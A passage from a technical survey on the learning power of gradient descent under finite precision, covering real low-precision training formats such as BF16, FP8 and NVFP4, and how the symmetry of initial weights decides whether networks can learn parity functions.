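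| Precision ρ | Full power for batches of | No stronger than SQ for batches of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1 | 1.0 million |
| 1/256 | up to 31 | 263 million |
| 1/4096 | up to 511 | 67 billion |

The constant 128 accounts for part of the gap, and it is probably larger than necessary. Without it, the last entry would still be about 525 million.

Where the SQ limit applies, it rules out learning parities by a wide margin. At ρ = 1/4096, the imitating SQ learner makes 10¹¹ queries of tolerance 2⁻¹⁵. By the counting argument for parities, each answer eliminates at most 2³⁰ of them, so all the answers together eliminate at most about 10²⁰ of the roughly 10³⁰ parities for n = 100.

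With the same model and ρ = 10⁻⁶, the SQ limit applies to batches of about 4 × 10¹⁵ examples or more. The earlier theorem required about 10⁶⁰ examples for random noise of that size, though worst-case rounding is more harmful than random noise.

### The undecided range

Neither theorem applies to batch sizes between about 1/ρ and log(n)/ρ², and the power of SGD in this range is unknown. SGD might still be able to imitate every sample-based learner, be limited to SQ learning, or have power strictly between the two.

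The proofs leave this gap because sample extraction fails once b is at least 4/ρ. Replacing one example in a batch changes an average by at most 2/b, which is then at most ρ/2. Two averages that differ by at most ρ/2 always share a permitted rounded value, the multiple of ρ nearest their midpoint. Rounding can therefore hide the replacement of any single example, so the learner can no longer recover exact counts.

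The random fluctuation of the whole average is much larger than the change from replacing one example. It is about 1/√b and stays above ρ until b reaches about 1/ρ². At ρ = 1/4096 and b = 100,000, for example, one replacement changes an average by at most 0.00002, less than a tenth of ρ, while the typical fluctuation is about 0.003, or thirteen times ρ. The rounded gradient therefore still depends on the batch as a whole, and an SQ learner cannot replace it with population averages. A better-designed network might use this remaining dependence to recover examples, but nobody has found a way to do so or proved that it is impossible.

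Abbe and colleagues left the question open in 2021, and later work does not appear to have narrowed the undecided range. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, adopt the same model and use the SQ limit under the same condition on bρ². Barzilai and Shamir analyse SGD with one example per step and no rounding, a case outside the undecided range.

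### Using the same examples at every step

For full-batch gradient descent, the condition for full power is almost the same, with the sample size m in place of b. If ρ < 1/(8m), full-batch gradient descent can imitate, in O(mn) steps, any sample-based learner that uses m examples. The imitation adds no error, because gradient descent can reuse the same examples and recover all of them with certainty.

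It does so by splitting the sample repeatedly. Take the first batch from the run above, {011, 100, 101, 110}, as the whole training set:

1. Three strings begin with 1, so one begins with 0.
2. Asking for the second and third bits of the string that begins with 0 gives 011.
3. Of the three that begin with 1, one continues with 1, and its last bit is 0. This gives 110.
4. Of the two that begin with 10, one ends in 1. These are 101 and 100.

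Six counts recover all four strings. In general, m(n + 1) counts are enough, and alternating between the two labels at most doubles the number of steps.

For full-batch gradient descent, the required precision depends on the total number of examples, m. At ρ = 1/4096, the theorem shows that full-batch gradient descent can imitate learners that use up to 511 examples. SGD with batches of up to 511 examples can imitate learners that use any number of examples, because it keeps collecting them from new batches. The number of bits needed for full-batch training grows only logarithmically with m, so O(log n) bits are enough to imitate any learner that uses polynomially many examples.

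The limit at coarse precision is much weaker than for fresh batches. Abbe and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent is no stronger than SQ learning if

mρ² > C·(Tp·log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ)).

With a fixed training set, the required number of examples depends directly on Tp, the number of steps times the number of weights, rather than on its logarithm. Fresh batches are independent of everything the learner has done before, so the proof only has to check Tp averages. When the training set is fixed, later queries depend on earlier answers, which were computed from the same examples. The proof therefore has to cover every query that training might make after any possible sequence of answers, and the number of such queries is exponential in Tp. For a million weights, 100,000 steps and ρ = 1/4096, the constants in the proof give a requirement of about 10²² examples, compared with 67 billion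 per batch for SGD.

Full-batch gradient descent can also simulate an SQ learner that makes k queries, using 2k steps with ρ = τ/16. This requires mρ² to exceed a constant times (k·log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ)). Unlike in SGD, taking more steps cannot compensate for a small sample.

Since the SQ limit weakens as the model grows, a larger model or longer training might overcome coarse rounding. It is an open question whether full-batch gradient descent with constant precision can imitate every sample-based learner using polynomially many steps and weights. In practice, people usually draw mini-batches repeatedly from one fixed training set. Abbe and colleagues expect similar theorems to hold for that procedure but did not work out the details.

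## How the precision model compares with real number formats

The theorems on gradient precision assume that the computer rounds every entry of the averaged gradient to a grid with uniform spacing ρ between −1 and 1. Hardware for training neural networks mostly uses number formats whose spacing depends on the size of the number, and a single training step mixes several formats. A model described as trained "in four bits" therefore does not have ρ = 1/16. Applying the theorems to such a model requires knowing which values the computer rounds and when.

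### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

The theorems assume rounding to fixed-point numbers, which are whole-number multiples of a fixed spacing, like prices in whole cents. A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits after the leading 1. With seven mantissa bits, neighbouring numbers differ by 1/128 between 1 and 2, but by only 1/131,072 between 1/1024 and 1/512. Rounding to the nearest number changes a value by at most about 0.4% of its size, even for small values, until the exponent reaches its lower limit. Still smaller values become zero, which is called underflow.

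| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Spacing just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 57,344 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

An FP4 number has a sign and one of only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format makes so few values usable by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor in FP8 and the whole array another in FP32 (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025). The similar MXFP4 format has blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors.

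Suppose the largest entry of an NVFP4 block is 0.012. Dividing by 0.002 turns it into 6, the largest FP4 value, so the block can hold 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.012. An entry of 0.0004 becomes 0.2 after scaling and rounds to zero. In a block whose largest entry was 0.001, the same entry would round to a nonzero value. The rounding error therefore shrinks in proportion when the whole block shrinks, but small entries next to a large one are rounded to something close to a fixed grid.

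Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely, so that the average result is exact. It rounds the small entry 0.0004 to 0.001 with probability 0.4 and to zero otherwise.

### Where a training step rounds

For each weight in a linear layer, the gradient is a sum over the examples in the batch. Each term is the product of an input to the layer and the derivative of the loss with respect to an output. In NVIDIA's four-bit recipe, the chip rounds both factors to NVFP4, adds the products in higher precision and outputs the sum in BF16 or FP32. The recipe also uses FP32 to add gradients across portions of the batch and across machines. About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in higher precision, as do attention, normalisation and the output layer. Engineers call this combination mixed precision.

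The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also works on an FP32 copy of the weights, known as the master weights. Suppose a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.001. In BF16 the next number above 1 is 1.0078, so 1.001 rounds back to 1, and a thousand such updates leave the weight unchanged. In FP32 they move it to 2. Stochastic rounding in BF16 would give each update a 12.8% chance of moving the weight to the next BF16 number, so the average progress would be the same as in FP32.

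Training in FP16 also needs loss scaling to guard against underflow, and Doron-Arad and Mossel mention this technique among current practices. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a factor such as 1,024 before the backward pass, which raises the same gradient to about 10⁻⁵, then divides the gradient by that factor in FP32 before the update.

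Adding many terms is the riskiest part of low-precision arithmetic. If a computer repeatedly adds 1 in BF16, the total stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back down. In FP32 the total stops at about 16.8 million. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), NVIDIA's FP8 units keep only 14 bits while adding. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek worked around this when training its V3 model, by moving the partial sums to FP32 after every 128 terms. For its later V4 model, DeepSeek rounds some gradients stochastically to BF16 before sending them between machines, but adds them in FP32 on arrival (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

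While training *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a language model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA reduced the precision for summing the output layer's gradients from FP32 to BF16 to save communication. Two auxiliary parts of the network, which predict tokens further ahead, also send gradients to that layer, each multiplied by 0.05. These gradients were essentially lost in the BF16 sums, and after about 8 trillion tokens the loss began to rise. Training recovered when the engineers returned to an earlier copy of the weights and restored FP32.

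### Large models trained in eight and four bits

DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and ran most of the matrix products in FP8, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, the relative loss of accuracy from using FP8 instead of BF16 was below 0.25%. DeepSeek attributes the small loss to high-precision addition and scale factors for small groups of numbers.

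Four-bit training was later done at a similar scale. The runs below used NVFP4 for most linear layers. The last column gives the relative difference in loss from higher-precision training, where a direct comparison exists.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per batch | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 6.0 million | Below 1%, rising to just over 1.5% at the end (against FP8) |
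| Llama, 8 billion | 160 billion | 4.2 million | 0.87% (against BF16) |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 25 trillion | 25.2 million | No direct comparison |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 20 trillion | 25.2 million | Below 0.4% on average (against BF16) |

The Llama result comes from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which compares ten low-precision variants. The gaps range from 0.87% for a variant with the last four blocks of layers in BF16 to 6.53% for an MXFP4 variant, so the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of the outcome. Each gap is calculated from the loss on a single final batch, which makes small differences between variants unreliable.

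The figure for Ultra is indirect too. NVIDIA took copies of the partly trained model at three points, trained them further in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. This measures the gain from switching late, which may differ from the gain from training in BF16 for 20 trillion tokens. Still, the gap also shrank with model size in the direct comparisons in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), from under 1% for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token to under 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion.

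Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested which parts of the recipe are necessary. They trained two models on a trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model finished within 1.2% of the BF16 loss, and the 30-billion-parameter model within 0.81%. Changing the backward pass gave the largest single improvement, chiefly through a method that makes gradient errors average to zero, as stochastic rounding does, but keeps them smaller. When they put every linear layer of the smaller model in four bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can detect a failure but cannot identify the best recipe.

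These gaps are small, but they are for text, where the labels correlate with many simple features of the input. A network can lose almost no performance on such data and still be unable to detect a signal as weak as that of a random parity.

### A small count in a large batch

The positive theorem for SGD depends on counting how many examples in a batch have some property. If the computer stores the average in floating point, the rounding error is relative to the size of the average, and the theorem's condition can be much stricter than necessary. No published theorem seems to cover this case, so the calculations below are only illustrations.

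If exactly one example in a batch of 4,096 has the property, the average is 1/4096. On a fixed grid with ρ = 1/256, this rounds to zero, the same value as for a batch with no matching examples. BF16 stores this average exactly, along with the average for every other count up to 256, because dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent.

Neither format can represent every large count exactly. If 1,001 of the 4,096 examples match, BF16 returns the average for 1,000 matches, because its neighbouring values in that range are four counts apart. The fixed grid returns the average for 1,008.

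Sample extraction, in which SGD recovers complete examples from averages, may tolerate this kind of error. While many examples match the current prefix, the learner uses the counts only to choose the next bit at random, so an error below 1% changes the probabilities slightly. It needs exact counts at the end, when one or two examples match, and floating point is exact there. For parities without label noise, the changed probabilities would do no harm, because any genuine example gives a correct equation. A full proof would also have to control the rounding inside the network, where the model of Abbe and colleagues assumes exact arithmetic.

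Four-bit products also differ from the model because the chip rounds before it averages. Suppose that, after scaling, an example contributes 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 to a gradient entry. FP4 rounds the factors to 1.5 and 0.5, so the contribution becomes 0.75. This is inaccurate, but it still changes the FP32 sum by 0.75. Rounding after averaging could have removed the example's effect completely.

An example does disappear if one of its factors rounds to zero. NVIDIA observed this in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), where 7% of the weights had a gradient of exactly zero by the end of training. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens. Many gradients below 10⁻¹² that BF16 had kept became zero in NVFP4. The number of zero gradients returned to normal when the engineers switched the model back to BF16.

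Stochastic rounding also falls outside the model. With ρ = 1/8, the model requires an average of 0.27 to become 0.25, whereas stochastic rounding returns 0.375 in 16% of cases. The proof that coarse rounding reduces SGD to SQ learning needs rounding choices that hide the batch, and random choices hide it less well. An SQ learner can imitate stochastic rounding by using the same random numbers with slightly different averages. The two rounded values then disagree with a probability equal to the difference between the averages divided by ρ. With a million weights, 100,000 steps and ρ = 1/4096, the averages must agree to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to keep the chance of any disagreement below 1%. This requires batches of more than 10³³ examples, compared with 67 billion for worst-case rounding.

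### Other theory about rounded training

Most theory about finite precision asks whether training still reaches a minimum or still generalises, and leaves open which targets a network can learn.

Rounding to the nearest grid point can stop training before it reaches the minimum. For example, if the loss is ½w², w moves on a grid of spacing 0.01, and the step size is 0.1, then at w = 0.04 the exact update is 0.004, which rounds to zero, so w stays at 0.04. Stochastic rounding instead moves w to 0.03 with probability 0.4 and eventually brings it to zero. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, cite convergence proofs by Markov et al., Xin et al. and Xia et al. for gradient methods with discrete or quantised numbers. A convergence guarantee does not imply that the network has learned the target. For a random parity, the population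 gradient is almost zero from the start, so a method can satisfy a criterion based on small gradients without learning anything.

Shin and Park study generalisation error, the difference between the loss on training examples and on new ones. They consider convex, smooth losses with bounded slope, and round each update to an evenly spaced grid. Without rounding, full-batch gradient descent with step size γ has a generalisation error of at most order γT/m after T steps on m examples. Rounding to the nearest grid point can raise the error to order γT/√m.

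The proof uses the loss −zLw, where z is 0 or 1 and L is a constant. The exact update is γL times the share of ones in the training set. Let γL = Δ, and take a training set of m = 101 examples. With 50 ones, the update is slightly less than Δ/2 and rounds to zero, so the weight never changes. With 51 ones, the update rounds to Δ, and the weight reaches TΔ after T steps. Rounding therefore increases the effect of changing one example from TΔ/101 to TΔ. A random training set is this close to the threshold with probability of order 1/√m, which gives the factor in the bound.

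Shin and Park prove that, for SGD with nearest rounding, replacing one training example has an effect of at most order γT/m when there is a single weight and γT²/m when there are several. With stochastic rounding, the generalisation error can grow with the number of weights, which does not happen in exact arithmetic. None of these bounds applies directly to deep networks, because their losses are non-convex.

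Doron-Arad and Mossel give a class of targets and an input distribution for which a constant number of training examples is enough in exact arithmetic, but rounding to q bits raises the number needed to at least order q.

Singhal and colleagues' lower bound limits which targets SGD can learn when it updates one weight per step. A known reduction turns the d-bit derivatives in their model into statistical queries (SQ), so the SQ limit for parities also applies to this form of SGD. Their rounding resembles that of four-bit hardware, but real training updates all the weights from the same examples. For a parity of 50 bits out of 100, the bound becomes trivial at 48 bits per example, which twelve weights with four bits each already reach.

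### Which condition real training meets

Nemotron 3 Super provides a concrete test. Each batch contained 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The theorems assume independent examples, so the sequence is the more natural unit, although the loss is an average over tokens. Full learning power requires bρ < 1/8. With 120 billion weights, about a million steps and δ = 0.01, the SQ limit requires bρ² to be at least about 5,800. For the floating-point formats, the table takes as ρ their coarsest spacing below 1, which is the spacing between ½ and 1:

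| How the computer stores the average | ρ | b = 3,072 sequences | b = 25.2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit fixed point | 1/16 | Undecided | SQ limit applies |
| BF16 | 1/256 | Undecided | Undecided |
| FP32 | 2⁻²⁴ | Full power | Undecided (bρ = 1.5) |

Only the first row reaches the SQ limit, and the recipes described above do not store averaged gradients that way. The FP32 row is closest to their practice, and it satisfies the condition for full power by a factor of almost 700 when each sequence counts as one example.

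That comparison covers only the rounding of the average, but the four-bit errors inside the network could also count as gradient errors. Suppose they alter each sequence's contribution by a random 10%. Over 3,072 sequences, the error in the average is about 0.1/√3072, or 0.0018, which is larger than the 0.0003 that a single sequence contributes to the average. The product bρ is then about 5.5, so the condition for full power fails. But bρ² is only 0.01 at any batch size, because independent errors shrink in proportion to 1/√b. A systematic error would not shrink as the batch grows, but it would also not be the worst possible error at every step, which the proof of the SQ limit requires.

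Real training with FP32 sums can therefore meet the condition for full power if the values inside the network can be represented exactly in four bits, as 0 and 1 can. With ordinary values, it falls in the undecided range. Nothing in these recipes brings training under the SQ limit, so that theorem does not show that large models are confined to SQ learning. Meeting the condition for full power would not make them universal learners, because the positive theorem also requires the specially built network and plain gradient steps. The Nemotron models start from ordinary weights and use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each gradient entry by its recent size.

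## Initial weights and symmetry

The emulation network can imitate any efficient learner because its designer writes a program into the initial weights. Even before training, the network processes input position 7 differently from input position 8. Independent random weights cannot encode such a program. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) proves that SGD is not universal when it starts from independent random weights. There are functions that are trivial to compute but that it cannot learn from such a start, whatever the network's size and depth.

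### Equivariant training

Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image in a training set, using the same shuffle each time. A fully connected network with independent random weights will learn the shuffled images as well as the originals, because it never had any information about which pixels were neighbours. Training with this property is called equivariant. In general, write A(D) for the predictor that training returns on the data distribution D, and g(D) for the same data with every input x replaced by g(x). Training is equivariant under g if the predictors

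A(D) and x ↦ A(g(D))(g(x))

have the same probability distribution, where the randomness comes from the initial weights and the training noise.

A small linear model shows why this holds. Let f_w(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (0.3, −0.1), and suppose we take one step of size 0.1 on the example (+1, −1) with label −1. The output is 0.4, the gradient is 1.4 · (+1, −1), and the new weights are (0.16, 0.04). If we flip the signs of the second input and the second weight before the step, the output is still 0.4, the gradient becomes 1.4 · (+1, +1), and the new weights are (0.16, −0.04). After the step, the weights in the two runs still differ only in the sign of the second weight.

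The same argument works for a fully connected network of any depth. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, and let M be a matrix that permutes, flips or rotates the inputs. A second run starts from the first-layer weights WMᵀ and receives the inputs Mx. Since MᵀM is the identity, WMᵀMx = Wx, so every hidden unit computes the same value as in the first run. The first-layer gradient is a column of derivatives, one per hidden unit, multiplied by the input written as a row, xᵀ. In the second run that row is xᵀMᵀ, so the update is also multiplied by Mᵀ, and after every step the second run's first-layer weights still equal the first run's multiplied by Mᵀ.

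It remains to check that WMᵀ is as likely a starting point as W, which depends on how the weights are drawn:

- Independent weights from any single distribution make training equivariant under permutations of the inputs.
- If that distribution is also symmetric around zero, training is equivariant under sign flips too.
- If it is Gaussian, training is equivariant under all rotations, because rotating a vector of independent Gaussian weights leaves its distribution unchanged.

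The training procedure has this symmetry, but the trained network usually doesn't, so permuting its inputs usually changes its output. Other architectures have smaller symmetries. For example, training a transformer without positional information is equivariant under reordering of the tokens.

### From one target to many

An equivariant learner succeeds equally often on a target f and on every transformed copy f(g(x)), as long as g leaves the input distribution unchanged. So if no single procedure can learn all the copies, the learner cannot learn f. The introduction used this argument with permutations to extend a result about a random subset of fifty positions to a given subset. Abbe and Boix-Adserà credit the general observation to a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) applies a similar idea to modular addition.

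Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure the variety of the copies by the alignment

κ = max over h of E_g ( E_x[ f(g(x)) · h(x) ] )²,

where g is a random transformation and h is any function with E[h²] = 1. The alignment is small if no single function correlates with many of the copies. Consider gradient descent on the population loss with step size γ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν on every weight, and clip the gradient of the network's output to length R. After T steps,

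P( loss ≤ E[f²] − ε ) ≤ γR√(Tκ) / (2ν) + κ/ε.

Here the loss is the average of (f_w(x) − y)², so E[f²] is the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

The proof adapts Abbe and Sandon's comparison with random labels, but uses all-zero labels. A random copy of f affects the gradient only through its correlations with the derivatives of the network's output. The average squared length of this contribution is at most κR², so the noise can mask it when κ is small.

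For the parity of 50 given positions out of 100, κ is about 10⁻²⁹. If a network has a million weights and trains for 100,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, a gradient of length at most 1,000 and noise of 10⁻⁶, its chance of improving the loss by at least 0.01 is at most about one in 200,000.

### Which functions fully connected networks can weakly learn

Every function on strings of n values ±1 is a weighted sum of parities,

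f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · p_S(x),

and its Fourier coefficient f̂(S) equals its correlation with p_S. The degree of a coefficient is the size of S. Under permutations and sign flips, the alignment works out to be the largest value, over all degrees k, of the sum of the squared degree-k coefficients divided by C(n, k). It can be large only if f has a noticeable coefficient at a degree where C(n, k) is small, which means near 0 or near n.

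Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks with independent symmetric weights can weakly learn a function if and only if some coefficient of degree O(1) or n − O(1) is at least one over a polynomial in n. Weak learning means that, with probability at least 9/10, the final loss is below that of the zero predictor by at least one over a polynomial in n.

The impossibility result covers every network of this kind. The positive result shows only that a suitable network exists, and the designer may choose both the activation function and the symmetric distribution. Its proof uses one hidden layer, a bump-shaped activation function, and weights that equal 0, +1 or −1, and it needs only one gradient step. Since one hidden layer is enough, additional layers do not enlarge the set of weakly learnable functions.

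Sign flips can show that noisy gradient descent cannot learn a function when permutations alone cannot show this. Let f(x) be 0 if the number of +1 inputs is even, 1 if it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and −1 if it leaves remainder 3. Permuting the inputs leaves f unchanged, so it produces no new copies. But flipping the signs of different sets of inputs produces copies so varied that the alignment is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so noisy gradient descent cannot learn f.

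When the weights are Gaussian and the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere, the corresponding condition is that f has a noticeable component among the constant-degree polynomials.

*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) applies the same argument to the Möbius function from number theory, which is 0 for integers divisible by a square greater than 1, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. The network receives an integer as its remainders modulo many primes, or as its digits in a prime base, with each remainder or digit written as a point on a circle. Adding a constant to a remainder then rotates its point, and training from Gaussian weights is equivariant under such rotations. For remainders, the alignment is tiny because of known bounds on how weakly the Möbius function correlates with periodic functions. For digits,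 Pozdnyakov extended earlier results from binary to other prime bases. Noisy gradient descent with polynomial parameters therefore fails to learn the function on any fully connected network. The theorem does not cover a transformer that learns its own encoding of the digits and trains with ordinary SGD, though Pozdnyakov expects it to fail as well.

All these bounds require an input distribution that the transformations leave unchanged. The distribution of photographs does not meet this requirement, since shuffling the pixels of a photograph produces an image that no longer looks like a photograph. Abbe and Boix-Adserà leave open what happens when the symmetry is only approximate.

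### SGD and the sum of the inputs modulo 8

The alignment bound applies to population gradients with added noise. For SGD on individual examples, Abbe and Boix-Adserà combined equivariance with the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN).

Permutations give a simple case. If SGD from independent random weights could learn the parity of the first half of the inputs from noisy labels, it could learn the parity of any hidden half, which is a version of LPN. A less obvious case is the sum of all the inputs modulo 8. It has no permuted copies, and anyone who knows the function can compute it by counting. (It depends only on the number of +1 inputs modulo 4, like the function in the previous example.)

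Suppose an attacker receives examples of a hidden parity p_S with Gaussian noise on the labels, and knows the size of S. Let s_i be +1 for positions in S and −1 for the others. Then

Σ s_i x_i = 2 · (sum of x_i over S) − Σ x_i.

If k of the inputs in S equal −1, the sum over S is |S| − 2k, and twice that is 2|S| − 4k. Modulo 8, the term 4k is 0 when k is even and 4 when k is odd, so it reveals exactly the parity:

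Σ s_i x_i = 2p_S(x) + 2|S| − 2 − Σ x_i (modulo 8).

For the hidden subset {1, 3, 4} and the input (−1, −1, +1, +1), the parity is −1 and the sum is 0, so the right-hand side is −2 + 6 − 2 − 0 = 2. Flipping the second coordinate gives (−1, +1, +1, +1), whose sum is also 2.

The attacker can now use SGD to find the parity:

1. Use the formula to turn each noisy parity label into a noisy value of the flipped sum modulo 8. This doubles the noise.
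2. Train the network on the original inputs with the new labels. Its target is the sum modulo 8 after an unknown set of sign flips.
3. Since training is equivariant under sign flips, the network learns this target as well as it would learn the plain sum.
4. For a new input, read off the network's prediction and solve the formula for p_S(x).

A network that learned the sum modulo 8 in polynomial time would therefore break LPN. The theorem applies to any independent symmetric weights, including Gaussian ones, and it extends to mini-batches, repeated passes over a fixed training set, and the optimisers Adam and AdaGrad.

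The result rules out only learning to an expected squared error of 0.0001 or less, so a cruder approximation might still be learnable. It also requires noisy labels, because Gaussian elimination would solve the attacker's problem if the labels were clean.

The LPN assumption is also slightly stronger than usual, since the problem must stay hard when the rate of wrong labels falls slowly towards zero as n grows. A label with Gaussian noise is occasionally so far from zero that it reveals the true parity, and only LPN examples with a low rate of wrong labels can be used to simulate such labels.

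### The full parity from ±1 weights

None of these arguments applies to the full parity, because permutations leave it unchanged and sign flips can at most negate it. The full parity is trivially easy in SQ theory, since a learner that knows the target needs no queries. Yet in the experiment with black squares, a network with ordinary random weights did no better than guessing.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that the outcome of training depends on the distribution of the initial weights. If every first-layer weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns the full parity perfectly.

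The reason is that changing one input always moves a hidden unit's weighted sum by exactly 2, and also reverses the parity. The sum therefore determines the parity, up to a sign that depends on the unit's weights. For n = 4 and a unit whose weights are all +1:

| Weighted sum | Number of inputs x | Parity | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| −2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
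| −4 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The correlation between the unit's output and the parity is (4 − 8)/16 = −0.25. Its magnitude shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n. At n = 100 it is still about 0.04, which can be detected reliably with a few hundred thousand examples.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues analysed the correlation loss, −y · f_w(x), with all output weights initially zero and the first layer fixed. One full gradient step gives each unit an output weight proportional to its correlation with the parity. A single unit's contribution to the output on a new input can have the wrong sign, but the average contribution over random ±1 first-layer weights has the sign of the correct label. With enough units, the network's output has the correct sign on all 2ⁿ inputs.

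On the order of n⁴ units suffice with ReLU, and on the order of n² with a clipped ReLU that never exceeds 5, because a unit's contribution fluctuates less when it is bounded. For parities that omit a constant number a of positions, n^(4+2⌈a/2⌉) ReLU units are enough. SGD with any batch size also succeeds in polynomially many steps. A similar guarantee holds for the full parity when both layers are trained with the hinge loss.

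### Why Gaussian weights fail

With Gaussian weights, flipping an input changes the weighted sum by an amount that depends on the input's position. One can no longer tell from the sum whether the number of −1 inputs is even or odd, and the correlation with the parity becomes exponentially small. To prove that training then fails, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues needed a measure that works for a single function.

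An earlier measure was the initial alignment, the largest average correlation between the target and any unit of the untrained network. According to *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022), noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network with suitably scaled independent weights cannot learn a Boolean function in polynomial time if this alignment is negligible. But the proof adds input positions so that the target has many permuted copies. The full parity then becomes the parity of n positions out of a larger number, which is a different task.

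Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues instead look directly at the gradient. Let Γ_f(w) be the population gradient for the target f, and Γ_r(w) the population gradient when every label is a coin toss. The gradient alignment is

GAL = E_w ‖Γ_f(w) − Γ_r(w)‖²,

averaged over the random initial weights. It measures how much the first gradient depends on the target.

For the correlation loss, coin-toss labels give a population gradient of exactly zero. Noisy training on such labels is a pure random walk, and if the initial weights are Gaussian, the weights stay Gaussian throughout. This makes it possible to bound the gradient alignment at every point of the walk. If it never exceeds a, then training on the true labels for T steps reaches an accuracy of at most

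½ + γT√a / (2ν).

The bound holds for any ±1 target, any input distribution and any network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer. When the target is a parity on at least half of the inputs and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with Gaussian initial weights, the gradient alignment is exponentially small in n. Noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss then needs exponentially many steps, exponentially many units or similarly extreme settings to beat guessing by more than an exponentially small amount.

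The two results use the same network, loss and algorithm, so the initial weights alone determine whether learning succeeds. However, the correlation loss is convenient for the proof because its gradient, unlike that of the square or hinge loss, does not depend on how good the current prediction is. The evidence for the hinge loss is only numerical. In a single ReLU unit with Gaussian weights, the gradient alignment falls faster than any polynomial would, and a few steps of training on random labels do not raise it.

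### Between ±1 and Gaussian weights

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues also studied weights of ±1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For σ up to a constant times 1/n, the full parity remains learnable with the hinge loss. Noise of that size changes a weighted sum by at most a small constant on every input, so the sums stay near their original whole-number values. If σ exceeds some large constant, noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss fails, although their proof omits the bound for the output weights.

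The experiments used a network with three hidden layers, trained on the parity of 50 bits with the hinge loss and SGD in batches of 64. Accuracy fell as σ rose. The network still learned something at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, but on longer inputs it failed at these values too. Training also failed with two other discrete distributions, one that set some of the ±1 weights to zero and one that drew weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. In both cases, flipping some of the input bits no longer changes the sum by exactly 2, so the sum stops tracking the parity.

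No later paper appears to have found the threshold between success and failure, but a rough calculation suggests where it may lie. The noise shifts each weighted sum by about σ√n, and the parity flips every time the sum moves by 2, so the noise multiplies a unit's correlation with the parity by about exp(−π²σ²n/8). For n = 50, this factor is 0.54 at σ = 0.1, 0.08 at σ = 0.2 and 0.004 at σ = 0.3, which fits the experiments. The factor stays above one over a polynomial in n as long as σ is at most of order √(log n / n). If this estimate is right, the threshold is well above the proved safe range of 1/n, but any constant σ is too large once n is big enough.

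### Any fixed parity above a minimal size

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proved a related theorem for any fixed parity whose subset is larger than a certain multiple of a logarithm. Like the Gaussian result above, it concerns one hidden layer of ReLU units, uniform inputs, the correlation loss and population gradients with added Gaussian noise.

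The main tool is a fact about a single threshold unit that is active when w·x > 0. If w is 1 on the positions in S and 0 elsewhere, the unit's correlation with p_S can be of order 1/√|S|. But for Gaussian w, the average squared correlation is below 6·exp(−|S|/4), so at |S| = 100 the typical correlation is at most about 0.00001. The derivative of a ReLU is a threshold, so these correlations control the gradient. Some regions have large gradients, such as the one around the 0/1 vector w above, but a random walk from a Gaussian start is very unlikely to reach them.

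With N hidden units and initial weights of standard deviation σ, the theorem requires n ≥ 30 and

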